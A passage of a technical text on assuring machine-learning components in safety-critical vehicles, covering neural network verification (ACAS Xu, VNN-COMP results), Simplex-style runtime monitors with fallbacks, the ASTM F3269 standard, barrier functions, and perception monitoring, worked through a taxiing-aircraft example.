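The method that needs the least computation is *bound propagation*, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both neurons therefore produce values between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove the property. The calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both reaching 1 at once.

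*Case splitting* recovers this information. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is again at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

Bounds can also be improved without splitting by using sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this line to both neurons gives

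y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the bound is exact. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate from layer to layer, so the bounds usually loosen.

One split determined the state of both neurons here, but in general each ReLU can be active or inactive independently of the others. A network with n ReLUs may therefore need 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

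Modern verifiers combine the two methods in *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds first, and if these are too loose, they split one neuron or part of the input range in two and calculate new bounds for each half. Neurons whose input is always positive or always negative need no split. Verification time therefore depends heavily on how many neurons remain uncertain, as well as on network size.

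### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues ran the best-known early test of verification on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored the right manoeuvre for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft computers. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

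Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier developers had tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the logic could still be wrong for inputs between the simulated ones.

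The verifier, Reluplex, starts from the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only if repeated repairs fail. The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
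| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
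| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical worst case. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

The last failure in the table exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In the 35 other cases, they judged the networks acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the property had not allowed for.

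Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. At one point they found an adversarial example with δ = 0.05 and proved that none existed with δ = 0.025. At another, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about 4 hours for δ = 0.1, because more neurons could be either active or inactive across the larger set of inputs.

### What verifiers can handle now

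An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress. The organisers run the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It uses sloping bounds like those above, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits neurons where necessary.

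Three verifiers solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds, although some had originally taken days. Results on other networks vary widely, as these figures for α,β-CROWN show:

| Network's task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
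| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but its perfect result doesn't mean that verifiers can handle any network of that size, because some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of layers as large language models, have about 2,000 times fewer parameters but proved much harder to verify. The success rates also depend on which problems are chosen. The transformer benchmark, for example, excludes images that a simple method could already verify.

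The most encouraging results for aviation concern networks whose inputs are a few hundred sensor readings. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties checked include robustness and monotonicity, the latter meaning that changing an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. Seven verifiers settled all 62 verification problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. Engineers can state what such a network should do over whole ranges of readings, so a proof can replace much testing.

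### Requirements that nobody can write over pixels

Properties are harder to specify for a network that processes camera images. The requirement "the network detects every runway" is clear to a pilot, but a verifier needs a definition of the set X of all images that contain a runway. As with the centreline, nobody can define this set by the brightness of individual pixels.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, while a perception network receives pixels. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that an acceptable error rate is fairly easy to specify for object detection. But an error rate brings back the statistical problem that a proof was supposed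 to avoid.

Local robustness avoids the difficulty by considering only images that differ slightly from a real one. For the taxiing network, this range is far too narrow. A strip of glare changes hundreds of pixels by perhaps 100 levels each, so a proof for changes of one or two levels to a dry-weather image does not cover it.

Physical changes can also define the set of inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers a camera that moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The winning tool settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems. But the taxiing aircraft rolls 1 metre between frames, about 100,000 times as far as the camera moves in the benchmark.

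Another approach uses a second network, called a generator, which produces an image from a few numbers. In a VNN-COMP benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system, the generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer can state a property for every position and heading in a range, and the verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which probably excludes images with glare if its training images contained no wet evenings.

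### Robust answers can still be wrong

A network that reports a distance of zero for every image is perfectly robust but useless. Similarly, if the taxiing network is wrong by 6 metres on an image with glare, a proof of robustness would show that it makes nearly the same error on all similar images.

Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories and were trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness.

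| Allowed change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The network trained for the larger changes is wrong on more than 40% of unaltered images. Bensalem and colleagues describe this as a conflict between properties that developers want at the same time. For the taxiing aircraft, accuracy in rain and glare would normally matter more than resistance to changes that only an attacker would make.

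### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, but the onboard computer rounds its results. If a verifier proves that an estimate never exceeds 3 metres, and the true maximum is 2.9999999, rounding could still cause the onboard code to produce 3.0000001 and violate the property.

Engineers can deal with this by proving a stricter property. If they can show that rounding never changes the estimate by more than a millimetre, a proof that the exact value stays below 2.999 metres also proves that the code's estimate stays below 3 metres. They still have to establish that limit on rounding and account for rounding in the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee correct results.

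The competition had to change its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to obey its limits exactly and recalculated every output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

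Verifiers also contain ordinary programming faults. Eight of the 13 competing verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

A verifier with no recorded errors may still have made some, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on other verifiers to find counterexamples. A low-ranked verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123, and the competition accepted them all. But the benchmark's designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so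 its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program could check, so that an aircraft developer would not have to trust the verifier itself.

### From the network to the aircraft

A property of the network still describes only individual outputs. Reluplex proved that 42 ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. A network could satisfy this property while alternating between "strong left" and "strong right", and the aircraft would fly roughly straight on. Katz and colleagues left for future work the proof that following the advice avoids collisions.

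Such a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which each output moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. A simplified version for the taxiing aircraft shows how it can work. Let d be the aircraft's distance from the centreline and e the network's error, so that the estimate is d + e. Suppose the controller removes a tenth of the estimated distance before the next frame:

new d = d − 0.1(d + e) = 0.9d − 0.1e

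If d and e are both between −3 and 3 metres, the new distance is at most 2.7 + 0.3 = 3 metres in either direction. The same argument applies to every later frame, so an aircraft that starts within 3 metres of the line stays there as long as no error exceeds 3 metres.

This argument assumes the aircraft can slide sideways. A real one has to turn first and may overshoot the line, so a proof for the real aircraft needs a better model of its motion. The proof also needs the 3-metre limit to hold for every image, and nobody knows how to prove that for a camera.

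VNN-COMP focuses on properties of the network alone. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition, ARCH-COMP, whose category for neural network controllers covers the closed loop. Researchers can also build a model of the vehicle into the network, so that an ordinary verifier can check what happens from one step to the next. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a small four-rotor drone. Its controller comes with a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state of the drone a number, much like a measure of energy. If this number falls at every step throughout a suitable region around the target, a drone that starts in that region stays there and settles at the target.

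Ladner and colleagues report that two verifiers settled all 80 drone problems, each of which covers a different range of the function's values. The verifiers proved the required behaviour in 68 problems and found counterexamples in the other 12. This is a closed-loop result, but for a very simple system. The benchmark's network has only 275 parameters, the controller receives the drone's state directly instead of through a camera, and a second small network approximates the drone's motion.

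The taxiing benchmark with the image generator comes closer to a camera-based proof. It divides the possible positions and headings into regions, and each problem is to prove or refute that the controller's output in a region stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and refuting one. Where the formula holds, engineers can use it in place of the network in the equations of motion and calculate where the aircraft could go. The result would still depend on how accurately the generator reproduces the camera's images.

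### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such proofs to AI systems in general, under the name *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that others can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

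The drone benchmark has a small-scale version of all three. The approximation of the drone's motion is the world model, the requirement that the Lyapunov function decrease is the specification, and α,β-CROWN is one of the verifiers. A general AI system might need a world model that includes people, markets or living cells.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, consistent with their view that fault prevention cannot be the main strategy for ML. They hold this view partly because fault prevention requires a strong understanding of the system's context. If the taxiing aircraft's world model leaves out baggage carts, the aircraft could hit one even with a correct proof that it stays near the centreline.

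Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that all three parts of their proposal involve hard technical problems, and suggested possible solutions. Their main answer is that dangerous AI systems need quantitative guarantees, which the usual alternatives cannot provide. The limits of testing support this argument, at least for very low failure rates. But the need for a guarantee does not show that anyone can produce one, and Bloomfield and Rushby's description still fits. The public results cover small systems with precise specifications, and nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose model.

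Zheng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still list the accuracy of such abstract models and the difficulty of writing specifications among the open research problems. They also report that verification scales very poorly when applied directly to large models. They would therefore focus proofs on components and interfaces that engineers can specify, and have a runtime monitor switch control to a verified safe controller when the learned one misbehaves.

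## Limiting a component's actions with a monitor and a fallback

Nobody knows how to prove that the taxiing network's error stays below 3 metres on every image. But the aircraft can still stay on the pavement if conventional code takes over from the network in time. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

### How Simplex works

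Simplex has four parts:

- The *unassured controller* is in charge most of the time. On the taxiing aircraft, it consists of the network and the steering code that follows its estimates.
- The *assured controller* is the fallback, and it is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Here it straightens the nose wheel and brakes.
- The *recoverable states* are those from which the assured controller can always keep the system safe.
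- The *switching rule* leaves the unassured controller in charge only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check.

Suppose the aircraft starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor works out whether the aircraft could still recover if the network kept control until the next check. If so, the network keeps control; otherwise, the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible. Either way, the aircraft is in a recoverable state at the next check, so the same reasoning applies for the rest of the journey. This argument holds however often the network is wrong, even if its outputs are random, although an aircraft with random outputs would be stopped most of the time.

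*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items, and then run a short check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is always correct, no matter how the fast sorting is done.

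A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the system could still recover after executing it. He finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

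The monitor and the fallback must be trusted in place of the network. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the unassured software cannot corrupt them, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite the faults it is meant to tolerate. A summary of the 2001 article by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, emphasizes a simple, reliable core rather than how much the components differ. The two-network sign reader described earlier depends on the networks not making the same mistake. Simplex avoids that dependence as long as its core is simple.

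### When the taxiing aircraft has to brake

The aircraft moves at v = 10 metres per second. Suppose the monitor needs t = 0.5 seconds to run its next check, switch to the fallback and build up brake pressure, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at a = 2 m/s². Before stopping, the aircraft rolls

vt + v²/(2a) = 5 + 25 = 30 metres

The monitor must therefore act while at least 30 metres of pavement remain along the aircraft's heading. This distance varies greatly with speed and grip. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. The last row below applies the formula to that speed.

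| Surface | Speed | Assumed braking | Pavement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 9 m |
| Dry | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 30 m |
| Wet | 10 m/s | 1 m/s² | 55 m |
| Wet | 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 1 m/s² | 89 m |

How much pavement an aircraft has ahead of it depends on both its position and its heading. An aircraft on the centreline has 5 metres of pavement on each side. If it points 10 degrees away from the line, it will reach the edge after 5/sin 10°, or about 29 metres, so the monitor brakes at once. If glare makes the network's estimate wrong by 6 metres and the aircraft drifts towards the grass at only 3 degrees, the monitor does nothing until the aircraft is 3.4 metres off the line. It then brakes, and the aircraft stops at the edge of the pavement.

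This version of the rule can fail because the network keeps steering during the half-second delay. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres from the edge, pointing 5.7 degrees towards it and turning further towards it on a circle with a 50-metre radius. It has 30 metres of pavement ahead when the monitor acts but only 11 when the brakes start to work, and it reaches the grass at more than 7 metres per second. The monitor should instead calculate how much pavement would remain ahead after the sharpest possible turn during the delay, and check that it is at least 25 metres. If the sharpest turn has a 50-metre radius, an aircraft following the line on a straight taxiway would have about 48 metres left, so the stricter rule wouldn't stop it.

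### Why the monitor needs its own source of position

If the monitor used the network's estimate of the aircraft's position, it would miss the 6-metre error. The aircraft could be on the grass while the estimate was zero, and the monitor would classify it as safely in the middle of the taxiway.

A second network using the same camera might not help much as a monitor. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) finds, in simulation, starting positions from which a network steers a taxiing aircraft off the runway. It traces some of these failures to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives a wider view of the runway when the aircraft starts to the left of the centerline. A monitor using that camera would have the same uneven view.

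A satellite receiver and an airport map avoid this problem because the receiver isn't affected by glare, nor the camera by buildings that block satellite signals. The monitor can also detect that the aircraft is heading for the edge without identifying the cause. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists a malfunctioning controller and obscured centreline markings among the possible causes of a runway departure, and a position check can catch either.

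But the receiver's measured position can also be wrong. If it can be off by 1 metre, the monitor has to treat the pavement as 1 metre narrower on each side. In the 3-degree drift, the monitor would then brake when the measured position was 2.4 metres off the line. A more accurate receiver would allow a smaller margin, but it might also be accurate enough to steer by, and then the aircraft wouldn't need the network to follow the line.

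Collins Aerospace tried the approach on Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the demonstration used several different monitors and that engineers verified a model of the architecture around the network. Collins reports that the monitors kept the system safe when its engineers simulated a defect in the learned component. This is evidence that the mechanism works, but the simulation can't establish how often the monitors would miss a real defect.

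### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, lists requirements for this kind of design. The standard, published by the standards organisation ASTM, calls the unassured component a complex function and the fallback a recovery function. A safety monitor chooses between them, and a switch carries out the choice. The safety assessment for the aircraft determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, switch and fallback.

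F3269 also requires an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor or fallback uses it. For example, if the aircraft's satellite navigation position jumps 20 metres in a tenth of a second, the input manager can reject the new reading, because an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second cannot have travelled that far.

ASTM distinguishes the limit the system must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. For the taxiing aircraft, the limit is the edge of the pavement and the threshold is 30 metres before it. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

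They also have to work out where the protection applies, which ASTM calls the system's coverage. It includes only situations in which the monitor can detect the problem and the fallback can recover from it. An icy taxiway is outside the coverage if the brakes cannot stop the aircraft in time, even if the monitor receives the aircraft's exact position. A spot beside the terminal where the receiver loses its signal is also outside the coverage, even if the brakes work. This differs from monitor coverage, defined earlier as the share of dangerous errors that a monitor catches in time.

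ASTM wrote F3269 for uncrewed aircraft, though it says parts of the standard may suit crewed ones. Runtime assurance appeals to developers partly because they may be able to improve the complex function after certification with less new approval work. However, ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

### Geofences, barriers and safe distances

A *geofence* compares a vehicle's position with a stored boundary, such as the edge of an airport that a drone must not enter. It assumes that the position and the boundary are correct and that the vehicle can respond in time. A drone with rotors can hover at the boundary, while a fixed-wing drone has to start turning well before it. The taxiing rule is essentially a geofence with a stopping distance added.

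Simplex replaces one controller with another. A *control barrier function* can intervene more gently by changing the ML component's command only as much as necessary. It gives each state a number h, which is positive if the state is safe and zero at the limit of safety. A filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant the engineers choose. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the ML component's command.

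For the taxiing aircraft, h can be the pavement ahead minus the braking distance, v²/4. If we ignore the delay and set α to 1 per second, the rule limits the aircraft's acceleration u to

u ≤ 2h/v − 2

At 10 metres per second with 45 metres of pavement ahead, h is 20 and the aircraft may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². With 35 metres ahead, it must not accelerate, and with 25 metres it must brake at the full 2 m/s². The aircraft therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at a single threshold.

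The guarantee assumes that the filter has the aircraft's correct state and an accurate model of its motion. Engineers also have to choose h so that an allowed command always exists. If they set h to the length of pavement ahead, the condition would permit a speed of 10 metres per second with 10 metres left, which is far too short a distance to stop in.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of rules for driving among other road users, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One rule sets the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. Meanwhile, the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time, t, and then brakes at rate b or harder. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the gap must be at least

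vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the gap must be about 40 metres. If B is only 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 32 metres, so the guarantee depends on using the correct value for the other car's braking.

Other RSS rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places with poor visibility. They all assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly, and detecting when it doesn't is a separate problem. RSS is designed to keep a car that obeys it from causing a collision, but another driver can still run into that car.

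### The record of ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The longest public record of a fallback taking over from an unassured controller comes from fighter aircraft, where the controller is the pilot. A pilot who blacks out, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target can fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. To prevent them, the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). ASTM uses a system of this type as a worked example for F3269.

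Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It continually predicts the aircraft's path. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/r rule, these results rule out failure rates above about 0.2% per pull-up, if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force started fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that the first pilot it saved was in a steep strafing dive, split seconds before impact.

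AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, but the count of saves alone can't confirm this figure because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The count also leaves out needless pull-ups.

The record is still good evidence that a simple rule can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller, but the conditions suit the method unusually well. Mountains don't move, so a map can show them in advance, and engineers understand the pull-up manoeuvre thoroughly. The taxiing aircraft has similar advantages when it nears the edge of the pavement, but not when a baggage cart crosses its path.

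### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

A monitor that protects against obstacles has to perceive them. Perception Simplex does this with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measurements into objects. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle x metres away if its height is at least

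kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. A more distant obstacle has to be taller, which limits the speed at which the car can be sure of stopping in time. If the ML component misses a dangerous obstacle that the algorithm has detected, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop.

The algorithm detects that something is there, but it has no information about lanes. The monitor may therefore stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane. ML perception can supply the lane boundaries, but designers normally keep unverified ML outputs out of a monitor. Synergistic Simplex allows them under stated conditions, which depend on how the ML function is connected to the obstacle detector that the monitor checks:

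- If neither function depends on the other's output, the monitor may use it. Bansal and colleagues put lane detection in this category.
- If the obstacle detector depends on the function, as it would on a step that prepares its images, the monitor may not use it. A single fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- If the function depends on the obstacle detector, as a route planner does, the design excludes it. The link would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

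The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. It assumes that the sensors and lane detection work correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection adds little risk, because a car that misjudges its lane can already drift into oncoming traffic.

Their own analysis shows that when lane and obstacle detection fail together, an unsafe action is more likely with Synergistic Simplex than with Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. For example, the monitor might wrongly place an obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle when it should brake. The chance of an unsafe action is f₁ with Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with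 Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no monitor. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, these chances are 50%, 70% and 90%.

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving model called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system had ten runs in each situation:

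| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed | Time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML component alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

Lane information reduced needless stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded system completed a run, because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. Synergistic Simplex has a second link for this situation. The monitor sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which can then propose a safe route before the car brakes. TransFuser++ cannot accept this information, so the researchers tested the link with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

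Ten runs without a collision only rule out collision rates above about 26%, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof. The weak point is the independence of lane detection. TransFuser++ is a single network trained end to end. If its lane and obstacle outputs share early layers, a fault there could affect both. The ban on shared earlier steps is meant to prevent this. Even separate networks could fail together in glare if they used the same camera.

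### When stopping is not safe

Braking is a good fallback on a taxiway because an aircraft that has stopped there is usually safe. On an active runway, braking could leave it in the path of a landing aircraft, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) notes that designers who use a monitor that can only disconnect a faulty function implicitly assume that losing the function is a lesser problem than its malfunction.

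Designers can provide several fallbacks and rank them by risk. While crossing a runway, the taxiing aircraft might first fall back to continuing slowly under satellite guidance, and brake only if that failed. The monitor should check that satellite guidance is available before the aircraft enters the runway. If the receiver has no signal, the aircraft should wait on the taxiway, where stopping is still safe. In Simplex terms, the middle of the runway is a recoverable state only if the assured controller can get the aircraft off it.

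This becomes difficult if the fallback needs its own perception. For example, a driverless car on a motorway may have to find a gap in the traffic and steer to the hard shoulder. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards may need ML, and this applies to such a fallback as much as to the monitor.

### Needless interventions

The taxiing monitor makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the aircraft stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of taxiing. ASTM therefore advises designers to set the threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate in mind.

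A perfectly accurate monitor can also stop the aircraft unnecessarily. On a bend, the pavement straight ahead runs out even if the aircraft follows the line exactly. With 5 metres of pavement outside the line, a bend of radius R leaves √(10R + 25) metres ahead. The 30-metre rule would stop an aircraft travelling at 10 metres per second on any bend with a radius below about 88 metres. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft needs only 9 metres and could take almost any bend, so it should slow down before it turns.

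Control can also pass repeatedly between the network and the fallback, which ASTM calls chattering. If the monitor brakes when 30 metres are left and returns control as soon as there is slightly more room, the aircraft may keep braking and releasing. Returning control only once 40 metres are available would prevent most of this switching.

Tuning can reduce needless interventions without weakening the protection. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the developers of Auto GCAS widened its protection and reduced nuisance activations by adjusting the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins. The fallback can also help the unassured controller avoid the limit. Bansal and colleagues describe Neural Simplex, a variant in which the fallback passes limited information to the unassured controller so that the fallback takes over less often.

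### Switching too late

The 30-metre rule fails if the aircraft slows less quickly than the monitor was designed for. If wet pavement limits deceleration to 1 m/s², the aircraft rolls 5 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 25, and still leaves the pavement at about 7 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second of delay also uses up 1 metre of the margin.

The monitor could always apply the wet-pavement rule and act with 55 metres left. But on a dry day it would brake whenever an aircraft on the centreline pointed more than about 5 degrees off the centreline's direction, while the dry rule allows nearly 10. Measuring the grip would avoid this trade-off but require another assured sensor.

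Damage can also make the calculation wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. If one of the taxiing aircraft's brakes fails, for instance, the aircraft needs more distance to stop and may pull to one side. They designed RSimplex to handle physical and software failures that occur together.

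### Hazards the rule does not cover

An aircraft can obey the pavement rule and still hit a baggage cart, take the wrong taxiway or cross a runway without clearance. Each of these hazards needs its own rule and a reliable source of information. The monitor can use the map to detect a wrong turn if it also has the assigned route. It needs clearance information from air traffic control and a way to detect the cart.

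Monitors may also recommend conflicting actions. If a cart blocks the far side of a runway, an obstacle monitor will recommend braking while a runway monitor recommends that the aircraft keep moving. F3269 requires an *arbitrator* to choose between conflicting recommendations. The arbitrator's priorities become part of the safety argument, and engineers have to verify them along with the individual monitors.

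### Faults that the monitor adds

A monitor can cause accidents. If builders move the edge of a taxiway and nobody updates the map, the monitor may brake an aircraft that is following the new line correctly. Sudden braking while the nose wheel is turned could make the aircraft skid. For this reason, F3269 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control passes from one source to another.

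The network can also interfere with the monitor if they share equipment. On a shared processor, a burst of image processing could delay the monitor's next check by half a second, which uses up 5 metres of pavement. Separate processors prevent this delay, but if they share a power supply, its failure could still disable both. Adding monitors doesn't necessarily help. Fenn and colleagues warn that extra monitoring increases complexity and can make verification harder.

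A monitor that fails silently may go unnoticed for months, because it looks the same as one that has detected no problem. F3269 requires designers to detect and handle such failures. The taxiing aircraft could test its monitor before each journey, while still parked, by feeding it a false position close to the edge and checking that the brakes come on.

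## Detecting when perception is wrong

A satellite receiver and an airport map let a monitor check the taxiing aircraft's position without the camera. Most perception tasks have no such alternative. Engineers use a network to find baggage carts, for example, because they have no other device that locates them reliably.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difficulty by dividing a system's knowledge into two models. The *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how far an aircraft rolls while braking. The *local model* describes what is around the system now. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and use it to check a proposed action, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this check is useless if the local model is wrong. If the network has missed a cart, a correct braking calculation will still find the taxiway safe because the local model shows it as empty.

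Engineers can test a perception model against labels that give the right answer for each image, but these labels are usually unavailable in service. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, note that engineers therefore rely on proxies, such as changes in a model's inputs or predictions. A perception monitor detects signs that usually accompany an error, so its value depends on how closely those signs correlate with errors.

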